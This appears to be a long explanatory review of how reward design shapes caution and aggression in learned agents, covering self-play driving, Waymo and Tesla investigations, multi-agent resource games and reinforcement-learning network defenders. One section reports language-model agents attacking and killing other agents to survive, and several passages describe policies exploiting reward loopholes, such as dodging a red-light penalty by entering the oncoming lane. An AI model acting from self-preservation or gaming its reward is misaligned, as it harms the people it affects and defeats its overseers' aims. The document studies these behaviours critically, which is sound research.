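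In a separate long test, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, but the two figures measure different things. In the long test, every car ran the same policy with its weights set for safety, so there were no drunk, distracted or hurried drivers. The researchers say that simulation alone can't support claims about real roads, and that they largely left out how a car perceives its surroundings.

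*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a University of Tartu team's attempt to build a similar system for its own city in Estonia. The team used networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and got worse results, but it measured the collision weight's effect directly. Each car's weight was drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a weight below 0.1, whereas about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's weight made little difference, so a cautious driver could do little to protect itself from a reckless one.

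For the benchmark tests, Sisask and colleagues set every weight to its maximum, and the cars still showed both kinds of failure. Some pulled out to pass another car, met oncoming traffic and got stuck, with both drivers braking and then waiting indefinitely. In tests with a pedestrian already on a crossing, the policy drove across in front of the person 15% of the time. The reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians, so raising the existing weights couldn't teach it to yield. In 16% of the violations the team inspected, the policy avoided the red-light penalty by using the oncoming lane so that it didn't touch the stop line.

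Cars that learn only from one another may also settle on customs that people don't share. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the main-road car yielded in 59% of cases, and hiding the line changed the outcome only once. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this mismatch as a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads, since policies that maximise reward may be unable to coordinate safely with people. One response is to add some human driving to the training, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

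### Waymo's move towards assertive driving

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, was known for years for its cars' extreme politeness. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Bindley describes cars that waited for everyone else at a stop sign, and a passenger stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. People began to notice a change in 2025. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported in June that the cars had started to roll forward at crossings once a pedestrian was nearly clear.

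Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and because it couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. He also said that the rules of the road sometimes conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so a person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will cross the line to get past, and Waymo's cars now do too.

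A simple ban on crossing the line would leave the car stuck behind the truck, much like the frozen robot. But once the car is allowed to break one rule for the sake of another, somebody has to decide which exceptions are reasonable. Bindley also reports an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers and a car that accelerated as soon as a man on a crossing had passed its bonnet. Ludwick wouldn't discuss particular incidents but said Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road.

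Waymo told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers. That is strong evidence that the service as a whole has been safe, though it is the company's own figure. It is weaker evidence about the assertive style, because the total includes miles driven before the change to that style. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculated that it takes about 30 million miles to support a claim that a car matches the human rate of fatal crashes, and pointed out that those miles must be driven again after any change to the planning software.

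### Tesla and the speed limit

While seeking approval in the European Union, Tesla promised that its cars would drive no more than 10% above the speed limit, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. This cap lets a car keep up with traffic that is moving slightly too fast, but it works only if the car identifies the limit correctly. Dagens PS reports that tests in Belgium and Denmark found that the cars could have trouble reading limits and signs.

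The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is considering a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in school zones. The petition concerns a fleet of about 1,000 vehicles, according to Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*. The evidence is three videos and four listed incidents, with no crashes or injuries, according to UA.News in *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

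NHTSA began a larger investigation in October 2025, covering 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a system that steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver supervises. According to a Xinhua article on 新浪汽车 (Sina Auto), *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In six of them, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle.

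### Investigations and recalls at Waymo

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after reports that its cars had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo updated the software and filed a recall in December for more than 3,000 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

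Waymo issued a further recall in June 2026, covering more than 3,800 cars, according to Dent (2026) in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that several had driven past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. In November, after more such incidents, California barred Waymo from its freeways and the company suspended freeway driving across the country. It then issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a fix. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand and followed a collision, according to The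 Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

None of these reports attributes an incident to Waymo's more assertive style. The school-bus recall addressed a defect that let cars pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". A car might do that because it gives too much weight to the delay or because it misreads the bus's signals. NHTSA's inquiry is meant to establish the cause. The remedies would differ, since a larger penalty for passing a school bus wouldn't help if the car had misread the signals.

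### Measuring caution and aggression

A designer who wants to see both failures has to count different things for each.

| Measure | A high count suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent stuck or blocking traffic | Too much caution | Someone else caused the blockage |
| Merges and turns not completed | Too much caution | The gaps really were unsafe |
| Being hit from behind | Too much caution, if the car brakes without need | The driver behind wasn't looking |
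| Collisions that are the car's fault | Too much aggression | Poor perception or control |
| Following or cutting in closer than the safe distance | Too much aggression | The assumed braking values are too strict |
| Running red lights or passing school buses | Too much aggression | The car misread the signal |

Crashes from behind are easy to overlook because under RSS the follower is normally to blame. A car that keeps braking for no reason can be hit repeatedly and still have a perfect at-fault record. The designer has to compare its total number of these crashes with that of human drivers on the same roads.

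The official actions against Waymo and Tesla described above all concern crashes, traffic violations or entering closed roads, and none concerns a car that delayed people. Waymo has its own reasons to measure delay because passive cars limited its growth in San Francisco, but outsiders have much less information about it.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as good driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as a collision. nuPlan doesn't penalise running red lights, but it rewards progress and penalises hard braking, so a car can improve its score by driving through them.

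Failed merges can show that an automated car is too passive, even when it avoids collisions. In one of Gigaflow's tests, an obstruction forces several lanes of motorway traffic into one. Partway through training, the drivers had learned to avoid collisions, but only those already on the right got past. After about 90 million km of practice, all of them merged reliably and without incident.

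## Resource games in which agents can disable one another

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a grid game in which an agent could disable its rival with almost no loss to itself and benefit from the rival's absence. In later games of this kind, agents used a similar weapon to stop others from exhausting a shared supply of food.

### Gathering

The game Gathering comes from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues' *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Two agents move around a small map collecting apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits "tag" the other agent, removing it from the game for a set time. Tagging itself brings no reward or penalty, so the tagger gains only the apples it can collect while the other agent is gone.

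Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps and measured aggression by how often the agents fired while both were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when a tag removed the rival for longer.

As a simplified case, suppose two equally fast agents split every apple that grows. An agent that tags its rival, removing it from play, doubles its intake until the rival returns, so tagging increases its total intake whenever the absence lasts longer than the aiming took. If apples grow back faster than both agents can eat them, the rival's absence adds nothing and the time spent aiming is wasted. The researchers call the time out of play the "cost of conflict", but it falls on the tagged agent, and raising it made attacks more attractive.

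The agents' design also affected how often they fired. Those that gave more weight to future rewards fired more, since the apples gained by tagging come later. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. An agent that rarely fires may therefore not have learned to aim. In a second game, Wolfpack, two hunters earn more by catching their prey together, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. The extra capacity helped agents learn the harder strategy, which was attacking in Gathering and cooperating in Wolfpack.

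Firing rates also don't measure whether an agent is too passive. An agent that never fires may be doing well where apples are plentiful, or losing most of them to a rival where they are scarce.

### Using the beam to protect the harvest

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), the beam fines its target instead of removing it. A successful fine takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Five agents share an orchard in a game called Harvest. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if three or more apples are nearby, a 0.5% chance if one is, and no chance if none are. If the group picks every apple early, none grow back for the rest of the game, but each agent does better in the short run by picking fast. Ordinary reward-maximising agents failed to sustain the orchard.

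Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents maximised. They borrowed a formula from the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in which an agent dislikes unequal outcomes:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own payoff, $r_j$ is another agent's, and $N$ is the number of agents. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, lowers the agent's reward when others have higher payoffs, as a crude model of envy. The third, weighted by $\beta$, lowers its reward when its own payoff is higher than others', as a crude model of guilt. The best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

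Suppose one agent in a group of five has picked 30 apples and the other four have 10 each. One of the four, with both terms in its reward, fines the leader:

| | Before the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 10 | 9 |
| Envy term | −25 | −3.75 |
| Guilt term | 0 | −0.36 |
| Reward it maximises | −15 | 4.89 |
| Total payoff of all five agents | 70 | 19 |

An agent interested only in apples would lose 1 by firing, so it would not fire. The envious agent gains almost 20, while the group loses 51.

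The games compute envy and guilt from a running total of each agent's rewards instead of a final score, and older rewards gradually fade from that total. An apple taken now affects both terms for many steps, which helps explain how a guilt weight as small as 0.05 can matter. If the total faded by 5% a step, an agent that stayed ahead of everyone would face a guilt penalty for each extra apple that added up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, as much as the apple was worth.

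Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt separately. In Harvest, one envious agent among five was enough to keep the orchard productive. It fined agents that picked too much, and the group ate far more apples over a longer period than a group of ordinary agents did. But the fines cancelled much of this gain, and the researchers call the result grossly inefficient. Guilt alone helped only a little.

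The opposite happened in Cleanup, a game in which apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly did the cleaning, without the losses from fines. Envy didn't help, because a fine can teach an agent to stop picking, but an agent fined for idleness still has to discover that the group needed it to clean. Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because other agents could exploit the guilty ones.

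Envy is also a poor guide to who deserves a fine. In Harvest, the agent that is ahead has often taken too much, so envious agents fine roughly the right target. In a smaller test, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent could press a button that destroyed the richer one's remaining apples, but gained nothing by doing so. Envious agents pressed it, even though the richer agent had done nothing except start with more.

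### Counting punishments that hit the wrong agent

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) gave agents a rule to enforce, which made it possible to count mistaken punishments. Groups of eight agents collected 24 kinds of berry, with each berry worth 4 points. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent collected it, every further berry became worth only 1 point. Because of this delay, agents playing without a rule never learned which kind was poisonous.

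In a second version, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. The game changed the colour of any agent that ate one, and the others could then punish it for a profit:

| Agent hit by the beam | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as a rule-breaker | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

The mark works like a perfect fault detector, but agents still had to learn what it meant and how to aim. With these rewards, a shot that is sure to hit someone raises the shooter's expected reward only if the target is marked more than 57% of the time. The group's total reward falls whether or not the target is marked, so punishment benefits the group only if it prevents enough poisoning later.

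Köster and colleagues counted hits on unmarked agents as misdirected punishment, and these hits fell first. Hits on marked agents rose as the agents' aim improved, then fell as agents stopped eating the forbidden berry, which they had no reason to avoid until others punished reliably.

A third version added a "silly rule" that also made a harmless berry taboo. At first this caused more violations and punishment. Later the agents broke the rules less often than agents with only one taboo, and they spent less time poisoned. Some groups with only the useful rule went back to punishing indiscriminately, but groups with both rules did not. Köster and colleagues think the extra violations gave agents more practice at recognising and punishing rule-breakers.

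The silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training. By the end, the burden of enforcing a pointless taboo had offset the benefit. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) had already shown formally that groups with more silly rules do better if those rules impose no burden. The case for silly rules was weaker in the berry game because that condition did not hold.

The researchers had written the berry rules themselves, but in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents had to work out the rules from one another's behaviour. All agents received a record of who had "zapped" whom with a beam, and of who had passed up the chance. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a small network that predicted whether the group would punish an agent in a given situation. Agents then earned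 a bonus for zapping when their classifier predicted punishment, and received a penalty twice as large for zapping when it didn't.

In one of the two games, berries grew faster when more of the map was planted with a single colour. Half of the 16 agents preferred red berries and the other half green. Each agent's colour showed what it had last planted, and agents that ate without planting usually turned grey. An agent zapped twice in quick succession lost 10 points and was removed for 25 steps. Agents with the classifier settled on one colour more often than ordinary agents and earned more in total.

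The agents' total number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the other, a version of Cleanup. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore compared how often agents were zapped when they were grey or a minority colour with how often they were zapped when they had planted the dominant colour. The larger the difference, the easier it was for punished agents to learn which behaviour was being punished. A designer who measured aggression by counting shots, as in Gathering, would have missed the improvement.

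But "wrongly aimed" now means only "unlike what the group usually does". If agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't, the classifier learns to enforce blue, even if none of them prefers it. This happened in some groups. The researchers also had to stop training the classifier partway through, because otherwise the group's earnings rose and then collapsed. This may have happened because agents were still firing at cooperators by accident, and the classifier learned to treat those shots as the norm.

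### Charging for a missed shot

Designers can also change how often agents attack by changing the penalty for each attempt. In FortAttack, a game from Deka and Sycara's *Natural Emergence of Heterogeneous Strategies in Artificially Intelligent Competitive Teams* (2020), five guards defend a fort against five attackers, and every agent has a laser that can kill opponents. The attackers win if one of them reaches the fort, and the guards win if they kill every attacker or hold out until time runs out.

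Both sides receive a reward for hitting an opponent and a small penalty for a shot that hits nobody. Deka and Sycara made that penalty larger for attackers because, they report, the attackers always won otherwise. They add that real attackers would avoid shooting too often, since it would give away their position.

If a hit earns a reward of $h$ and a miss incurs a penalty of $m$, a shot has positive expected reward when its chance of hitting exceeds $m/(h+m)$. With a hit reward of 3, an agent should fire at anything above a 25% chance if the miss penalty is 1, but wait for a chance above 50% if the penalty is 3. A larger penalty mainly discourages shots that are unlikely to hit and leaves good ones worthwhile.

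The guards first succeeded by firing continuously, which killed anyone who entered the area in front of the fort. The attackers responded by going round the side, and later by sending most of the team up one flank to distract the guards while a single attacker waited on the other. The guards learned to spread out. These attacking strategies relied on evasion, which the higher penalty would encourage, but the attackers' other rewards also favoured reaching the fort.

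Deka and Sycara give the signs and relative sizes of the rewards but not their values, and they don't report win rates under different penalties, so the strength of the effect is unknown. A small penalty for missed shots also carried little risk in FortAttack because there were no bystanders. A guard that fires all the time would be a much worse defender if harmless visitors also approached the fort.

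The designers used other rewards to discourage passivity. Attackers received a small reward for every move towards the fort and a small penalty for retreating, so they had little reason to wait out of range for long. Guards received a penalty for leaving the fort, which discouraged them from chasing attackers across the map.

### Peaceful among copies, defeated by strangers

An agent that always trains with the same partners may behave well only with them. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that DeepMind released in 2021, tests for this by placing trained agents in games with others they did not meet in training. These unfamiliar agents are trained in advance, and they are a minority in some tests and a majority in others. The score is the average reward of the tested agents, so it falls if they let others exploit them or if they start fights that leave them worse off.

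Leibo and colleagues had already shown with Gathering why such a test matters. They had agents play each other after training, some peaceful from training with plentiful apples or short removals, and others aggressive from training with scarce apples and long removals. Most of the social dilemmas that resulted were prisoner's dilemmas, in which two peaceful agents do better than two aggressive ones, but each agent does better by being aggressive whatever the other does.

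| Pairing | What happens |
|---|---|
| Two peaceful agents | Both collect apples undisturbed |
| Two aggressive agents | They take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples |
| One of each | The aggressive agent repeatedly has the apples to itself, and the peaceful one never does |

A peaceful agent tested with its own copy would score well and never fire. With an aggressive partner, it does worse than a second aggressive agent would, because it never removes its rival. It may also be bad at dodging if no agent has ever fired at it. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with more stored experience to learn from fired less, and suggested that the extra experience made them better at evading the beam, so attacking brought less reward.

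Peace can also depend on which agents are in the group. The agents in Harvest that stopped over-picking did so when an envious agent was there to fine them, and they might start again in a group without one. A group that had learned to punish everyone who didn't plant red would clash with one that had settled on green, although each group would look orderly on its own.

One remedy is to train agents against varied opponents, as Sony AI found with Gran Turismo Sophy. Deka and Sycara trained a single set of guards against all the attacking strategies that had emerged earlier, choosing one at random for each game. The guards' reward then rose steadily instead of going up and down as each side adapted to the other. But this reward came from games against the strategies used in training, so the result doesn't show how the guards would cope with a new one. *SocialJax* (2025) is a more recent suite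 for evaluating agents in social dilemmas.

### Language models that attack under scarcity

Agents in the earlier games learned to attack by trial and error, but a language model can choose to attack without practice, based on a written description of the rules. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested eight models this way on a grid where every step uses up energy. They gave the agents no goal, but told each one that it would die if it ran out of energy, and that it could share energy with others or "attack and kill" them to take theirs.

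In the harshest test, two copies of a model stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The researchers repeated the test with one sentence added to the instructions, telling the model it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy, original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
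| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some attackers announced what they were doing. One apologised to its neighbour before attacking.

GPT-4o's attacks mostly stopped when its instructions described the situation as a game, which Masumori and Ikegami interpret as a sign that its aggression reflected a real survival instinct. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the model responds to how the instructions describe the situation. The instructions had already supplied both a motive for killing and the means. The researchers saw similar behaviour with milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", so the word "kill" probably wasn't responsible.

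The samples also seem small, since every reported percentage fits six trials per model and prompt. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with the original instructions and one of six with the extra sentence. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The result for Gemini-2.5-Flash is even less certain because the paper's text reverses the two figures in its table.

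They also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, which would match the effect of network size in Gathering, but their results support this only weakly. GPT-4o attacked and its smaller version didn't, but GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked, and the two Gemini models attacked equally often under the original instructions. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

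The test also doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity the way Gathering did, because the researchers didn't run a matching version with food. In a longer simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. This suggests it was less aggressive when food was available, but the number of agents and much else also differed.

The two-agent test can't measure passivity, since no action would have let both agents survive for long. Staying still used one unit of energy a step, so killing the other agent extended the survivor's life by at most about 20 steps. Many peaceful pairs searched for food together until both died.

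In another experiment, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When the route crossed poison that the instructions described as deadly, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o and three others, which often hesitated at the edge or turned back. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro always went ahead, but they advanced only about seven squares on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path. This may mean that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, the agents that turned back would not have reached it by obeying either.

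## Network defence agents: protecting a network without shutting it down

Disabling another agent was an attack in the resource games, but a network defender often has to disable a machine to do its job, which disrupts the people using it. Companies already automate some of these responses with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when an alert matches a known pattern. Researchers hope to replace the rules with agents that learn when to respond. Rice, Park and Kwasinski know of no defender in production that learned its responses by reinforcement learning (*What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, 2026), so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators.

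### What the defender sees and does

The most widely used simulators come from the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions to build automated defenders. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2, which simulates a factory's network of 13 machines. The attacker starts with full control of one office worker's machine, which the defender can't take back. The attacker tries to reach the operational server, which the factory needs in order to run. Firewalls block the direct route, so the attacker has to go through the company's enterprise servers first. On each machine it looks for a weak service, exploits it to gain limited access, and then tries to become an administrator. Once it controls the operational server, it can disrupt the factory's work, which is called an impact in the simulator.

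The defender receives four bits of information about each machine. Two indicate whether the attacker has scanned or exploited it, and two indicate how much access the attacker seems to have. At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which are the following actions applied to different machines:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Monitor | Looks for suspicious activity across the network |
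| Analyse | Examines one machine closely |
| Remove | Ejects an attacker with limited access, but fails against one who is already an administrator |
| Restore | Resets a machine to its original state, which works even against an administrator but interrupts the machine's users |
| Decoy | Sets up a fake service, which wastes the attacker's time and can reveal its presence |

### Why a reward for security alone leads to a shutdown

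A defender rewarded only for protecting its targets can get the maximum reward by cutting off access to the whole system at once. This stops the attacker but also locks out the users. *Learning automated defense strategies using graph-based cyber attack simulations* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2023) gives this as the reason for penalising the defender for its own actions.

Their simulator uses an attack graph, a map of the steps an attacker can take and the further steps that each one opens up. At every time step the defender can switch on one more defence, which blocks part of the graph, or do nothing. It relies on an intrusion detector that sometimes misses attacks and sometimes raises false alarms. In simplified notation, its reward is

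$$r(t) = -\sum_i d_i\, c_d - \sum_j f_j\, c_f$$

where $d_i$ is 1 for as long as defence $i$ is on, and $f_j$ is 1 only at the moment the attacker captures target $j$. Nyberg and Johnson set the running cost of a defence, $c_d$, to 1. They set the cost of losing a target, $c_f$, to one and a half times the total time the attacker would need to complete every step in the graph.

Suppose that total is 100 time steps, so the penalty for losing a target is 150. Running a defence for 100 steps carries a penalty of 100, so it is worth switching on if it saves one target. Running two such defences carries a penalty of 200, so together they must save at least two targets to be worthwhile. In the experiments, the trained defender did better than simple rules, including one that switched on a defence at every relevant alert, but its performance fell as the graphs grew.

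However, the downtime penalty stops accumulating when the episode ends, which happens as soon as the attacker has no steps left to take. A defender that quickly closes every route is therefore penalised for only a short outage, whereas in a real network the services would stay closed until somebody reopened them.

### The price of a restore

CAGE 2 has no action that disconnects a machine, so the nearest thing to a shutdown is to keep restoring machines. The standard reward charges for that:

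$$R = -0.1\,(h - 1) - s - b - 10\,m$$

Here $h$ is the number of ordinary machines on which the attacker is an administrator, and $s$ is the number of servers. The defender incurs a penalty of $b = 1$ when it restores a machine, and $m$ is 1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from $h$ because the defender can't recover the attacker's first machine.

Restoring a server incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids a penalty of 1 for each step that the attacker would have held it. Restoring an ordinary machine also incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids only 0.1 per step, so it takes ten steps to break even. If the defender assigns probability $p$ to the attacker being there, and the attacker would otherwise stay for $n$ steps, restoring increases expected reward when $pn > 1$ on a server and when $pn > 10$ on an ordinary machine. This calculation leaves out the main reason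 to clean an ordinary machine, which is to stop the attacker from using it to reach the servers.

The organisers also included an attacker called Sleep that does nothing, to test whether defenders react to threats that don't exist. The defenders in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) consistently scored zero against it, the best possible result, so they weren't restoring healthy machines.

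The same study shows how sensitive training is to the size of the penalties. The researchers retrained the winning CAGE 2 defender with altered penalties and scored every version on the original scale. Dividing all the penalties by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it raised the average loss over 100 steps from 17 to 44 against Meander, an attacker that works methodically through the network. Multiplying the larger penalties by ten while leaving the 0.1 penalty alone raised the loss to 42. Neither change made a significant difference against B-line, an attacker that already knows the network's layout and heads for the operational server, so a designer who tested only against B-line would have missed the problem.

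CAGE 4, a later challenge with several defenders, also simulates ordinary users. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), the defenders lose points when users can't reach a resource, whether the attacker broke it or a defender blocked or restored it. Penalising the disruption itself is closer to what a company cares about than a fixed penalty for each restore.

But Rice and colleagues found that the simulator applies the flat penalty for restores too, although the reward tables in its documentation don't mention it. The penalty applies even when the simulator discards the restore command because the defender is still busy with an earlier action. It accounted for 41.4% of the points lost by KEEP, one of the challenge's two reference defenders, and for about 40 of the 51 points separating KEEP from the other.

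Because of the fee, an agent that makes better decisions can still score lower. By KEEP's own criterion, 45.6% of its restores were correct, compared with 65.2% for a hand-written rule. The rule also recovered more, but it finished 333 points behind KEEP, almost entirely because it kept sending restore commands to busy defenders. When the researchers held each command until the defender was free, they no longer found a clear difference between the two.

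### Five rewards compared

A designer could avoid choosing so many reward values by rewarding only the outcome. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tests this in two simulators. In the Yawning Titan experiments, the machines are arranged in a chain. The attacker enters at a fixed point, attacks on 90% of steps and always succeeds, while the defender can scan the network, restore a machine or place a decoy. The other simulator, MiniCAGE, is a faster version of CAGE 2 with its bugs fixed, and the experiments there use the B-line attacker.

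| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 when the attacker holds no machines | +1 when the attacker holds no further machines and is still among the office machines |
| Sparse negative | −1 when the attacker holds every machine | −1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 for each machine the attacker holds | Not tested |
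| Complex dense negative | The same, plus charges such as 0.5 for a restore and 0.25 for a decoy | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

The complex reward is a simplified form of the rewards that come with simulators such as Yawning Titan. Yawning Titan's original reward subtracts 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it, and adds 0.5 when the defender does nothing. Bates and colleagues could not find a justification for these values.

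For each reward and setting, the study trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each one over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. It couldn't compare the agents by reward, since each group had a different one. The simulators also report the state of the network only at the end of a time step, so if the attacker takes a machine and the defender restores it within the same step, the usual record shows no break-in. The study's *ground truth score* is the number of machines the attacker held during the step or at its end, whichever is larger. If the attacker held three partway through and two at the end, the score is 3.

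The Yawning Titan results below are averages over networks of 2 to 50 machines and three turn orders (attacker first, defender first, and random).

| Reward | Machines compromised, on average | In the worst 5% of results |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 |
| Complex dense negative | 6.21 | 6.52 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 |

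The sparse negative reward fails because it gives every state short of total defeat the same score. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on this reward averaged 0.0, the maximum, while the attacker held about nine machines. The signal also fades as the agent improves, because a better defender loses the whole network less often. The sparse positive reward avoids this problem because each episode starts with a clean network, so the agent earns the reward from the beginning and stops earning it as soon as it makes a mistake. Bates and colleagues say that this is partly why the reward works, and they don't claim that sparse rewards are better in general.

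The dense rewards' much worse results are harder to explain. The penalty for restores can't be the reason, because the simple dense reward has no such penalty and did no better. In the 50-machine network with the attacker moving first, all 25 sparse positive agents found the best possible policy and none of the dense ones did. That policy also gets the maximum simple dense reward, since it leaves the network clean at the end of every step, so the agents trained on that reward failed to learn the behaviour that would have maximised it. The researchers used mostly default training settings, so careful tuning might narrow the gap, though the sparse positive and positive-negative rewards also did better with a second learning algorithm.

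The winning policy restored a machine on all 100 steps. The attacker broke in on 90% of steps and the defender immediately undid it, which gave a ground truth score of 0.9. The score counts break-ins but not outages, so it does not reflect the disruption to users. When the defender moved first, the sparse positive agents instead placed decoys on 99% of steps and almost never restored anything. Decoys worked well enough in that order of play to make restores unnecessary, so the agents were less disruptive even though their reward did not encourage this.

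None of the rewards produced agents that defended well against an attacker whose timing was unpredictable. When the order of play was random in the 50-machine network, the attacker held an average of 18 machines against the best group of agents and 31 against agents trained with the complex dense reward.

### Whether sparse rewards lower the risk

In MiniCAGE, the sparse positive reward had the best average, but by a small margin and with worse results on some other measures.

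| Measure in MiniCAGE | Sparse positive | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|
| Machines compromised, on average | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Machines compromised, worst 5% of results | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Restores per episode | 66.3 | 85.6 |
| Restores of ordinary office machines | 62.9 | 16.3 |
| Times the attacker became administrator of an enterprise server | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Times it became administrator of the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
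| Impacts on the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce policies with lower risk, but their results support this only in Yawning Titan and not in MiniCAGE. In MiniCAGE, sparse rewards did worse on the paper's own measure of risk, the worst 5% of results, and the operational server, which the defender is meant to protect, suffered about nine times as many impacts. The pattern was the same with the second learning algorithm, where the sparse positive reward had a slightly better average but a worse upper risk figure.

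The researchers acknowledge the worse tail in an appendix and offer two explanations. The agents may not have explored enough during training, or the best way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice the enterprise servers and keep the attacker busy there. They call the second strategy untenable in a real network, but that depends on the network. A factory operator who loses far more from a stopped production line than from infected office servers might well prefer it.

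The sparse positive reward may contribute to the impacts. Once the attacker has moved beyond the office machines, the agent gets no reward, whatever happens next, so it has no reason to defend the operational server harder than any other machine. But adding a penalty for impacts didn't help. The positive-negative agents suffered 2.56 impacts an episode, and the agents penalised only for impacts 4.93.

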